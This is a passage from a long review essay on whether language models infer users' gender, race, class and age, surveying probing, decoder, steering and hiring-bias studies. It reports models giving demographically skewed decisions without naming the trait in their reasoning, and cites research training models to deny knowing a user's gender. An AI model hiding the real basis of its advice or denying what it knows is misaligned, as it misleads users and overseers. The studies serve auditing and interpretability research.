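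An equivalent test for occupations would compare "I'm a nurse" with "my neighbour is a nurse". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes are more likely to pass because their training included distractors, but a probe that can tell the user from the neighbour when both traits are stated may not be able to when one trait is only hinted at.

Another approach is to hold everything except the hints constant. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses sets of five-turn dialogues that differ only in their hints about race, gender or age, with neutral filler in the baseline version. This prevents a probe from relying on differences in the underlying scenario, but the probe can still learn the hints themselves if the same ones appear in training and testing. Matched dialogues therefore address Garg's objection only when the probe is tested on new hints.

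An even simpler method is to change a single feature of one message. In informal tests on a small Llama model in 2026, adding one emoji switched the gender reading in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. The same probe was oddly insensitive to better evidence, giving a 94% probability of "male" for a neutral question, 97% for a message containing "my husband and I", and about 50% for "as a mum of three". Changes in these readings may show which features influence the network, even though the percentages are unreliable.

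### What the model assumes and what is true

Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that displayed their probes' readings during a chat, and 19 people tried it. After six turns, the readings matched the participants' own accounts of their age, gender and education 78% of the time. All the participants had degrees, 11 were women, and only two were over 35, so a display that always showed "adult, college-educated, woman" would have scored higher, about 86%, assuming nobody was over 64.

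The dashboard showed one male user as female, and the chatbot kept recommending dresses to him. Although the reading was wrong about his gender, it accurately reflected the chatbot's assumption.

Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, focus on this difference in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025). They point out that researchers usually train probes on the user's actual traits, even though the aim is to learn what the model takes those traits to be. They propose measuring a model's "revealed belief", the assumption implicit in its answers. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a model that gives the rate for the euro has apparently assumed that the user is French.

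They fine-tuned a second copy of the model as a decoder, rather than fitting a probe for each trait. The decoder receives the first copy's activations in place of a row of dummy tokens and answers questions about them in ordinary English, such as what gender the model has inferred for the user. For training, they wrote system prompts that revealed a trait and user questions whose answers depended on it. They kept the cases in which the model's reply fitted the trait, and gave the decoder only the activations from the user's question. That question might be how many calories to eat per day, which doesn't reveal how often the user exercises.

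They then tried the decoder on PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose participants had filled in a survey. To find the revealed belief of Llama 3.1 8B, they had it write a mock Wikipedia entry and a mock obituary for each user, and kept the conversations where both implied the same gender. The decoder's answer matched that gender 73% of the time and the user's actual gender 61% of the time. When asked directly, Llama gave the actual gender 56% of the time. A linear probe trained on actual genders was worse than the decoder at predicting the gender implied by Llama's texts.

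The decoder may recover the user's words from the activations and make its own guess. Since it started as a copy of Llama, it would tend to make the same mistakes, so the higher match with Llama's assumptions doesn't rule this out. An experiment on individual neurons, the network's small units, gives better evidence. Choi and colleagues found 14 neurons that strongly affected whether Llama took a user to be French. Increasing their activity shifted Llama's answers towards France, and the decoder's answers shifted too, although its training had included no such changes to neurons. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, have since trained decoders to predict a model's behaviour from its activations more generally.

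Other work on real conversations also found much lower scores than studies of role-played ones. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that probes on Gemma and Llama generally beat simple baselines only in some of the later layers. When the researchers asked Kimi to guess users' gender from PRISM conversations, it scored 58.6%, while always guessing the most common gender scored 49.8%.

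Language models can nevertheless infer traits from real text more accurately than a conventional classifier. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested a language model on chat histories after removing everything users had explicitly disclosed about themselves. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, the model reached 0.76 for gender and 0.86 for country, while a conventional classifier reached 0.64 and 0.52. If the classifier's score is treated as a rough baseline, the model closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score for gender and 70% for country. This shows that the model can infer these traits from text when asked, but not that it forms the estimates during an ordinary chat.

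### Age, health and mental state

Several studies have tested age, with mixed results. The 2024 probe scored 0.98, the same as the wording alone. In the conversations that Neplenbroek and colleagues built, the probes on Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" when users had said nothing about their age, which looks more like a fault in the probes than a belief about the users. In the anonymised chat histories, the language model scored 0.51 for age and the conventional classifier scored 0.48. Kimi did slightly worse on age than if it had always named the most common group.

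Hardly anyone seems to have probed activations for a user's health, although it is among the most sensitive attributes. Exercise frequency, one of the 80 traits in Transluce's training data, is fairly close to a health attribute. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) gives healthcare as a reason for its work, but it looks inside models for race and ethnicity, not health.

There is more evidence that a system can infer health information from the text of conversations. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, took 240 profiles from an American health survey and had Claude play each person in a chat about how they were feeling, with instructions to treat personal details as private. A separate model then inferred the profiles from the transcripts, recovering at least one sensitive mental health attribute,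 such as a history of counselling or the use of medication, in 239 of the 240 conversations. The chatbot had access to the same clues, but whether its activations represented these attributes is untested.

There is also little work on mental states. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (Soni, Chitale and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of using a model's activations to predict psychological facts about writers. The aim is useful prediction, which doesn't require matching anything the model assumes about the writer. In the informal tests on the small Llama model, a probe for mood only partly separated the user's own feelings from the emotional tone of the conversation.

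### Why a reading is closer to belief than to intention

A successful probe shows that some state of the network carries information about the user. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age without being beliefs, so this alone doesn't show that the model believes anything about the user. But some of the states in these studies also have two features typical of beliefs. They can be mistaken, as when Gemma's activations indicated the wrong race for a white user, and they can affect replies to requests that don't mention the trait, such as the request for the festival story. Whether these features are enough for a belief, or even for a state that is about the user, depends on one's theory of representation. If they are enough for a belief, a model could meet the Model Penal Code's test for acting purposely towards a user's gender.

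These studies do not show whether a model intends to use the trait, or to treat people differently because of it, because their probes are trained on labels that describe the user. If two advisers both realise that a client is a woman, and only one of them wants to keep her out of medicine, a probe for "woman" would give the same reading for both. Researchers could in principle train a probe on a different label, such as whether the adviser is trying to change the client's plans. But they would first need examples in which they already knew what a model was trying to do, and there is no agreed way to establish that.

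Reading a trait accurately from a network's activations doesn't show that the network relies on what was read. Choi and colleagues used two decoders that were about equally good at reading user traits from Llama's activations. For each decoder, they adjusted the activations until its output changed, for example from "female" to "male". With the decoder that read every layer, Llama's behaviour usually changed to match. With the one that read a single middle layer, Llama's behaviour changed much less.

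## Experiments that alter the inferred trait

If changing a network's estimate of a user's gender changes its reply in the expected way, the estimate probably helped produce that reply. Such experiments have given good evidence that sensitive attributes affect some models' answers. Showing that a model intends to use them would take a different experiment, which nobody seems to have run.

### Why a readable trait may go unused

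A network's later layers use some features of the activations but not others. For example, a layer might have two activations, the first of which tracks the user's gender, and the next layer might multiply the first by 0 and the second by 3. A probe on the first activation would identify gender accurately, but changing that activation would not affect the reply.

Later layers may also make little use of a trait. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an example in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. The model's activations encoded the user's age group, but the model was poor at naming it and at adapting its answers to it. Steering the activations towards the correct age group improved both, and steering them the other way made both worse. The later layers could therefore use the information, but made little use of it at its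 ordinary strength.

### Steering, ablation and causal mediation

Let $h$ be the list of activations at some layer, and let $v$ be a gender direction of length 1. Steering replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ablation removes whatever lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

Here $h \cdot v$ is a single number, the activations' position along the gender direction. Suppose this number averages 3 for women and 1 for men. Steering with $\alpha = -2$ moves a typical woman's activations to the men's average. Ablation moves them to 0, which is further from the women's average than the men's average is, so removing a trait this way doesn't make the user neutral. A third method, affine editing, moves everyone's activations to the midpoint, which is 2 here.

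Causal mediation analysis asks how much of a cue's effect on the answer passes through the user model. In the dancer's case, researchers would run the network on her conversation and on a copy that mentions boxing. They would then run her original conversation again, but give the user model the value it had in the boxing version. If $Y(c, m)$ is the probability of recommending nursing, given a cue $c$ and a state $m$ of the user model, then

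$$\text{total effect} = Y(\text{dance}, m_{\text{dance}}) - Y(\text{boxing}, m_{\text{boxing}}),$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(\text{dance}, m_{\text{dance}}) - Y(\text{dance}, m_{\text{boxing}}).$$

Suppose the network recommends nursing to the dancer 60% of the time, to the boxer 40%, and to the dancer with the boxer's user model 45%. The total effect is 20 percentage points, of which 15 pass through the user model. The other 5 reach the answer some other way, perhaps through a direct link between dancing and nursing.

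### From the cue to the user model, and from there to the answer

Chen and colleagues used this approach in *What Kind of User Are You?*, which covers several open chatbots and the same four traits as their earlier dashboard. They first measured how the input affects the user model, for example by deleting single words from a user's message and recording how far each deletion moved a probe's reading. They then measured how the user model affects the answer by shifting the activations along the probe's direction while the chatbots responded to 120 requests.

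Editing the user model had the same effects on the answers as stating the user's traits in the conversation, and it had an effect in every language model tested. Gradually raising the estimate of a user's socioeconomic status gradually changed the prices of the items the chatbot suggested. This is better evidence than a single changed answer, because an edit that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to move prices in step with the trait.

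The two measurements don't by themselves show how much of a cue's usual effect passes through the user model. A mention of dance classes might move the gender estimate only slightly, while the researchers' edit moves it a lot. The chatbot could then respond strongly to the edit even if dance classes affected its advice mainly by another route. The conversations also came from role-played users, although probes trained on them identified the self-reported gender of real Reddit commenters with 89.5% accuracy.

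The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers choose the direction. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one small set of weights to compress a model's activations into 128 numbers, and another to write those numbers into a second copy of the model that had not received the conversation. They adjusted both sets until the second copy's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user matched the first copy's. The 128 numbers therefore had to contain the model's answers about the user in a form the model could use.

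On Llama 3.1 8B, steering with these numbers changed the model's answer about the chosen trait in 78% of tests, compared with 21% for steering the raw activations and 13% for random edits of the same size. A weak steering result may therefore mean that the researchers picked a poor direction, rather than that the trait has no effect on the model's output. These percentages come from questions about the user, such as what gender the user probably is. For ordinary requests, Holmov and colleagues give individual examples, including a changed film recommendation.

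### Hiring decisions

Some of the best evidence that editing a trait can remove its effect comes from a study of job applications, where the trait belongs to a candidate the model reads about, not to the user. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed models the same CV under different names and pronouns and asked whether to interview the candidate. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four open models (Gemma 2 27B, two sizes of Gemma 3, and Mistral Small 24B). Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

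With short, simple prompts, the instructions worked and the gaps between groups were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps persisted when the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's description of its culture.

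Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model mentioned race or gender as a factor. They looked especially closely at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. One CV described a long career in military and government IT. The model called the skills transferable and recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, but cited the lack of experience at modern technology companies and rejected the application when the name was Todd Baker.

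A human recruiter who wrote these two assessments might be hiding a preference or unaware of one. We can't tell from the model's reasoning which comparison is closer, but the reasoning does show that a trait's absence from a model's stated reasons is poor evidence that the trait played no part.

To reduce the gaps, Karvonen and Marks used affine editing on the four open models. They computed the average activations for Black and for White people in a separate set of short, invented decision scenarios. The difference between the averages, after scaling each activation by its usual spread, was the race direction, and they found a gender direction in the same way. While a model read a CV and made its decision, they moved its activations to the midpoint along both directions, at every layer and for every token. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. Simple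 ablation had left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The editing also worked when a candidate's race was only implied. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from CVs and listed candidates as members of an alumni network, either at a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates, and editing the race direction removed most of the gap. If a model had linked Morehouse directly to "interview", without using any representation that names also activate, this edit should have made little difference.

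This result suggests that these models converted the college into a representation of something like race before deciding, which bears on the defence that a model responded to a proxy and not to the sensitive attribute. The same experiment could show whether a remembered hobby affects career advice through inferred gender, but only OpenAI could run it on GPT-5.

The editing had side effects. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. In one realistic setting, the smaller Gemma 3 model's average acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67%. Moving every candidate to a neutral midpoint would ideally close the gap without changing the average much, so the edit probably altered more than the model's treatment of race and gender.

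### How interventions can mislead

An edit can put a network into a state that no conversation would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common methods of editing activations all push them outside their natural range. This can be harmless, for instance if the unnatural part has no effect on later layers, but it can also switch on a pathway that is otherwise inactive.

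The paper illustrates the danger with a toy network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. It has three units and answers "A" if any of them is active. Ordinary A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no ordinary input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to a certain B input makes the network answer "A", but only by activating the third unit. Someone who looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that this is how the network recognises A. Similarly, steering towards "female" might produce more recommendations of nursing through a pathway that no real woman's conversation activates.

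Another problem is that one direction may carry several traits. When Holmov and colleagues steered one trait in Llama, the model's answers about the other twelve changed 37% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random edits. Some of these changes may be reasonable inferences, since a new estimate of a user's education should perhaps change the estimate of their income. They still make the results hard to interpret. If steering towards "woman" also lowers the estimate of income, either change could be the cause of different career advice.

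*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* tested whether ablation can avoid this. The researchers gave three models conversations with cues to two traits, such as race and gender, and removed the direction for one trait. They then counted how many of the recommended films were stereotypically associated with each trait. The count for the targeted trait fell significantly in only seven of 18 settings, and the other trait's count stayed the same in only three of those seven. In the clearest success, on a Mistral model, the share of gender-stereotyped films fell by 17 percentage points and the share of race-stereotyped films hardly changed.

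The researchers derived these directions by comparing conversations that contained cues, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, with neutral ones. Removing such a direction might remove information about Kwanzaa as a topic rather than about the user's race. The researchers accept this, and do not claim that the models infer a user's identity before recommending films.

Removing a trait from a model's activations can even make its answers differ more between groups. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave models the same viewing history twice, once with a sentence saying the user was a woman and once with a sentence saying the user was a man. They scored the difference between the two lists of recommended films from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). In Qwen3-32B, removing the gender direction from five layers made the activations in the two runs almost eight times more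 similar, but the difference between the lists rose from 0.36 to 0.76.

If the word "woman" also affected the recommendations by another route, that would explain why a difference remained, but not why it doubled. The edit may have made the recommendations erratic in general, and comparing it with an equally large edit in a random direction would help to check this. Until then, the result is a reason not to treat a failed ablation as proof that a trait was unused, or a large change as proof that it was used.

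Finally, an intervention may have a much larger effect than the trait has in ordinary use. In the film study, an ablation strength of 1 removes a direction exactly, but the researchers used strengths up to 5. A strength of 5 reverses the activations' component along the direction and makes it four times as large. At that strength, the share of race-stereotyped films that one Qwen model recommended fell by 13 percentage points. This shows that the direction can influence recommendations, but not that it normally accounts for a change of that size.

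Real conversations also contain weaker and messier cues than most experiments. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* added questions about matters like benefits and medical care to real chat histories. Between any two demographic groups, the models' answers differed on at most about 2.5 questions in 50, and the topic of the earlier conversation predicted the answers better than the user's group did. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on explicit cues scored up to 0.99 on similar examples but only about 0.4 on the traits that models inferred from natural conversations. Editing a model along a direction found with explicit cues may therefore not reproduce what happens when it infers a trait from natural conversation.

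### What a positive result means for intention

Suppose an experiment avoids these problems, and editing a model's estimate of a user's gender changes its career advice about as much as an ordinary cue does. The estimate would then be a causal means to that advice. An intended means normally has to be causal too, because otherwise the plan would not work.

A thermostat's reading is also a means in that sense and would pass all three tests, yet few people would say that the thermostat intends to use it. Holding a lighter near the sensor is a form of steering, and it turns the heating off. Disconnecting the sensor is a form of ablation, and the heating then no longer follows the room's temperature. A mediation analysis would show that nearly all of the effect of cold air on the boiler passes through the reading.

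The difference is clearer when the reading fails. If a gardener relies on a thermometer to protect her seedlings and it breaks, she will borrow another or put her hand on the soil. Losing the thermometer gives her a problem to solve, which is one of Bratman's marks of an intended means. A thermostat with a disconnected sensor doesn't look for another source of information.

An experiment could create the same problem for a language model. Suppose the dancer asks which size of running shoe to order without stating her gender, and the model can ask questions and open a file of her past orders. While the model reads her messages, researchers move its estimate of her gender to the midpoint. They must stop the edit before the model begins to reply, or it would also erase any information about her gender that the model obtained later.

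If the model intends to use gender to choose the size, it should ask about gender or open the file more often with the edit than without it. It should then choose a size that fits what it finds, or try something else if the file is empty. The increase should not appear when the user only wants to convert miles into kilometres, or when the researchers make an equally large edit in a random direction.

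Researchers would need to rule out two other explanations. The network might have a second pathway that automatically supplies the user's gender when the first one fails, so that the model chooses the right size without searching. Or the model might ask about gender because shop assistants in its training data do. Researchers could make the second explanation less likely by hiding the user's gender somewhere unfamiliar, such as in an invented customer code the model has to decipher.

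The closest existing evidence is about staying on topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards irrelevant subjects. In 3.8% of its responses, the model broke off and gave a better answer to the original question while the steering continued. This is a kind of adjustment under interference, but the model was returning to its task rather than continuing to use a fact about the user.

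Even a clear result with running shoes would show only that the model intended to use gender to find the right size, not that it aimed to treat women differently. A version with career advice would reveal more, because a user's gender is not a good reason to recommend nursing over medicine. If a model that had lost its estimate of the user's gender tried to find it out before recommending either career, it would be hard to argue that its reliance on gender was a side effect.

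## Observed behaviour of deployed models

Outsiders cannot edit the activations of GPT, Claude or Gemini, so they study these models by changing what a user writes and comparing the replies. Some recent models give almost the same salary advice whether they infer that a user is rich or poor, yet recommend different novels to users whose writing styles suggest different genders. This selectivity might mean that a model controls how it uses its inferences, but it could also arise without any control.

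### Salaries, symptoms and novels

In August 2026 a researcher informally tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. One test used two invented users who never stated their class. Over several messages, one mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same question about salary. Gemini suggested about $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second. When the researcher later asked it to estimate their incomes, it gave $800,000 to $1 million for the first and around $85,000 for the second. The income estimates differed roughly tenfold, while the suggested salaries differed by about 2%. Claude showed the same general pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to give a figure but named "Aspen" and "boarding school" as cues.

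Names had a similarly uneven effect. In fiction, the models gave a character called José an income of about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000. When users named José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha asked for help with a budget, the models based all four budgets on $4,000 a month. Users with a range of names also asked about chest symptoms, and all 40 replies told them to seek medical evaluation.

Lighter requests turned out differently. Users who included an emoji and two exclamation marks when asking for a book were more likely to get romance, while those who asked bluntly were more likely to get science fiction or thrillers. Travel suggestions focused more on safety and wellness for feminine-seeming users, and more on adventure and nightlife for masculine-seeming users.

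The same researcher had earlier steered three small open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B) towards higher socioeconomic status, which raised their salary recommendations by 141%. Steering sets the strength of a trait artificially, whereas a mention of Aspen only hints at it, so the contrast doesn't show that the larger models have learned restraint. A fairer comparison would give the small models the Aspen conversation too.

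The salary result may have an explanation other than restraint. The right salary to ask for depends mostly on the job and the local market, which are the same for a rich applicant and a poor one, so a model that answered the question well would give both about the same figure. The book result is also ambiguous. An emoji suggests a playful mood, and a bookseller with no view about the customer's gender might respond by recommending something light. The researcher acknowledges this problem, although when asked, the models did say that the emoji user was probably a woman.

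### A remembered sport

In the August tests, inferred identity had little effect on career recommendations. The GPT-5 experiment by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a much larger effect. Male-typed jobs made up 82.7% or 62.5% of recommendations, depending on the sport stored in the model's memory. Each figure has a margin of error of 5.3 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

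The two results may be compatible, since GPT-5.6 is a newer model and the cues were different. The form of the question probably matters too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's user asked which of two jobs would be best and told the model to "just respond with the one suited for me". That instruction makes even a slight leaning visible, whereas in an open conversation the model could discuss both jobs. A sport may also suggest strength or competitiveness, which could affect the choice of job whatever the user's gender.

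When GPT-5 refused to give career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", it did so by asking for more context. It may have refused because the advice would be based on gender, or because it had too little other information, whereas a remembered sport gave it something to base advice on. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested one condition with a stated gender and one with a sport. A third condition with neither would help to separate these explanations.

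### The same résumé in twelve versions

The largest of these hiring experiments, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), concerns job candidates rather than users. It used twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name, title, pronouns and some of the descriptive wording. One administrator appeared both as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

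Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness. Most of these models were older or smaller than those in the August tests. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. Karvonen and Marks, who measured interview decisions rather than salaries, had found that models favoured women.

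Because names and wording changed together, either could have caused the gap. Keita and colleagues therefore took 300 of the résumés and combined male names with the female-coded wording, and female names with the male-coded wording. They ran this test on four models, since OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5. The table shows how much each change raised the estimated salary, with brackets around effects that were not statistically significant:

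| Model | Male name, recruiter | Male-coded wording, recruiter | Male name, senior expert | Male-coded wording, senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | (−0.41%) | 1.03% | (−0.19%) | 1.49% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | (0.45%) | 1.51% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 1.99% | 1.68% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | (0.47%) | 2.85% |

"Male name" here includes the title and pronouns. The effect of the name is better evidence that gender itself matters than the effect of the wording, because "Mr." is not a job qualification, while having been a "technical lead" might reasonably raise someone's pay.

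When Keita and colleagues still showed the models the whole résumé but told them to use only the name, the gap widened in eight of the ten combinations. The fairness-trained role narrowed the gap in seven of fifteen comparisons and widened it in two.

The models also suggested ten jobs for each version, and the lists for men and women had few titles in common. This difference may not reflect discrimination, because lists also vary between runs of the same prompt. In a small check on GPT-4o-mini, the overlap between the top five jobs for men and women was 0.527 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the overlap between two answers to an identical prompt was 0.517. Anyone who compares single replies from a chatbot needs a baseline of this kind.

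### Group differences without an inference

Groups can receive different advice even if the model never infers which group a user belongs to. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* added advice questions to real chat histories and found that the models' recommended salaries differed by at most about $571 between the most distinct groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel, and lower ones after conversations about budgets or looking for work. Younger people talked about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower recommendations.

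Gemma's salary recommendations for two users who had discussed different topics differed by $1,678 on average if the users came from the same group and by $1,681 if they came from different groups. Topics also affected advice in ways nobody would plan. Users who had talked about pets were more likely to be advised to see a doctor, for no obvious reason. Likewise, Gemini's extra $2,500 for the user who mentioned Aspen might be a response to the topic rather than to the user's wealth.

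Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models. They signalled a user's race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, then asked about healthcare, salaries or the law. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured.

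The researchers also asked each model to guess the user's race from the same prompts. OLMo-2 never guessed "Black" from African American English, yet that dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. The dialect must have affected the advice in a way the guesses didn't reflect, perhaps through grammar or formality. GPT-5.2's salary advice is more consistent with the model using an inferred trait. It differed by about $1,239 depending on the race the model guessed, while the race the researchers had signalled had no significant effect. For healthcare and legal questions, GPT-5.2's guess made no significant difference.

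Most ordinary requests would not reveal an assumption even if a model had one. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), researchers searched 1,000 real prompts for ones likely to reveal an assumption about gender, and tested 57 such prompts on an ordinary Gemma model and on one with a hidden assumption that its user was female. Both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them.

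### Control, habit or a rule from post-training

Suppose a model infers a user's gender and uses it in book recommendations but not in salary advice. If the model could have left gender out of the book recommendations too, its use there looks more like a choice. This matters because the formal definitions of intention require an alternative. If the pattern is only a habit, the model may not have made such a choice.

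A habit could produce the pattern because the training text already treats the topics differently. People writing about salaries mostly discuss jobs and cities, while people recommending novels say a lot about who would enjoy them. A network that imitates both kinds of writing would be selective without withholding anything. Habit would also explain the effect of pets on medical advice, which would be strange for a model to allow deliberately.

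Post-training could add a rule on top of the habit. The researcher who ran the August tests suspects that post-training has changed when social associations are allowed to affect a reply, roughly by separating possible harms from matters of taste. A crude rule of this kind would respond to explicit labels but miss the same trait when it is expressed another way.

In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) tested 14 models for this weakness. They adapted 100 everyday dilemmas from the DailyDilemmas collection and recorded which option was better for a person in the story. They either stated that person's gender and race or had the model work them out from a logic puzzle. Learning the person's identity turned the models away from the better option more often when they had to infer it than when it was stated, by 4.4 percentage points on average. It turned them towards that option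 only 0.9 points more often. The models solved nearly all the puzzles, so they rarely lacked the information.

A puzzle also gives a model more work, and in a further test that extra work accounted for most of the gap in smaller models. In the most capable models, the missing label seemed to matter more, but their gaps were smaller, and GPT-4o became more favourable to the people described. The results give some support to the idea that models follow a rule that depends on labels. Such a rule could also explain why GPT-5 refused questions that mentioned gender and answered ones that mentioned sport. It would not explain why Gemini gave its rich and poor users similar salary advice, since neither group had stated their class.

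A model that controls its use of an inferred attribute should use it when it is relevant to the question, whatever the attribute's label or the question's topic. The two users from the August test could each ask what salary to request and then what rent they can afford. Income should affect the rent answer but have little bearing on the salary answer. Using the income estimate only for the rent would be better evidence of control, particularly if the model did the same with questions that post-training is unlikely to have covered.

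Another approach is to tell a model to ignore the trait. The researchers who studied real chat histories instructed models not to base their advice on any user characteristics, but this helped only with political questions. That is evidence against reliable control in those models. It is weaker evidence where the topic, rather than an inferred trait, changed the advice, because a model can't ignore an inference it never made. The effect a model has to ignore may be large. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding race and gender to a scenario shifted GPT-4.1's answer by 3.85 logits on average, enough to turn even odds into about 98%. Part of that shift was systematically more positive for some groups.

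Control and post-training are compatible explanations, because control is a way of working that post-training could produce. Similarly, a recruiter who learned in a training course not to consider marital status may still have to exercise judgement to leave it out. The existing experiments on deployed models are mostly consistent with habit and fairly shallow rules. They don't rule out control in the newest models, but no one has yet run the tests that would best reveal it.

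### What models can report about their users

A model's ability to report what it has inferred about a user may be evidence that it is aware of the inference. In an informal study, Llama-3.2-3B reported users' ages poorly, and steering improved its reports. The study also tested whether the model's age estimate updates when the user changes. In 48 conversations, a new user took over partway through, such as a mother taking the keyboard from her child. Probe readings changed almost at once if the new user announced the change, and within about two turns on average if not.

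The reports came from separate conversations with a single user. When asked directly, the model usually answered "child", regardless of the user's age. The researcher also assigned a random six-character code to each age group and asked the model to include the right one in its reply. Steering helped with the codes too. This makes the result more convincing, because steering towards "older adult" might make those words more likely without the model using an estimate of the user's age, but it has no such link to a random code.

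This result partly meets a standard from Comsa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which counts a self-report as introspection only if the state it describes helped to cause it. *Don't Ask* (2026) is stricter, concluding that a self-report should not be used to measure a state unless it has been shown to track that state before the question. In that study, steering models along emotional directions changed how they rated their own states, but the ratings did not track particular states well.

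Gemini's estimates of its users' incomes don't meet this condition. The researcher asked for them after Gemini gave the salary advice. Gemini could have worked them out then by rereading the conversation, as any human reader could, and may have had no estimate when it gave the advice. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about experiments in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. For one type of label, simple classifiers that saw only the input matched or outperformed the models, so predicting those labels did not require access to anything internal.

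A better test would make the model's estimate differ from what the text suggests. Researchers could shift the model's estimate of the dancer's gender towards "man" while it reads her messages, stop the edit, and then ask what it had assumed. If it answered "a man", that would be hard to explain as a new inference from a conversation about dance classes.

Models' denials are no more reliable. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to give advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that they knew the user's gender.

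Accurately reporting a user's gender would not show foresight. Under the Model Penal Code, gender would be a circumstance, while foresight concerns results. A model that can tell a user who mentions dancing that she is probably a woman may be unable to predict that it will recommend nursing to women more often, or that she might act on the recommendation. Researchers could test for foresight by asking a model how its advice would change if she had mentioned boxing instead, then comparing the answer with the advice it gives over many conversations.

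A model that correctly predicts its own bias might still be drawing on general knowledge, because its training text contains plenty of discussion of biased chatbots. Researchers could check by asking other models to predict the same behaviour. If the model predicted its own bias better than the other models did, and still gave the skewed advice, it would be in much the same position as an adviser who knows that she mentions nursing more often to her female clients.

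## Functionalist and sceptical accounts of machine intention

A model that predicts its own skewed advice resembles a human adviser only if a network can foresee and intend things at all. Philosophers disagree about this partly because they disagree about what an intention is. Some think a system has intentions if attributing them is the best way to explain what it does. Others think an intention is an internal state with a particular role, so one has to examine the system's internal workings to find it. Sceptics think language models lack something more basic, such as goals of their own or the ability to mean what they say. On most of these views, there is a fairly good case that the user model is about the user's gender, but a weak case that it is an intention.

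### Intention as the best explanation of behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess program is to suppose that it wants to protect its queen and believes that a bishop is under threat. He called this the intentional stance. One could also predict its moves from its code or the physics of the chip, but hardly anyone could do so in time to play. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, stress that the stance is a strategy for prediction and implies nothing about what the program is really like. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, argues that people need the stance more for chatbots than for ordinary software, because knowing about graphics cards and network layers is little help in writing a prompt.

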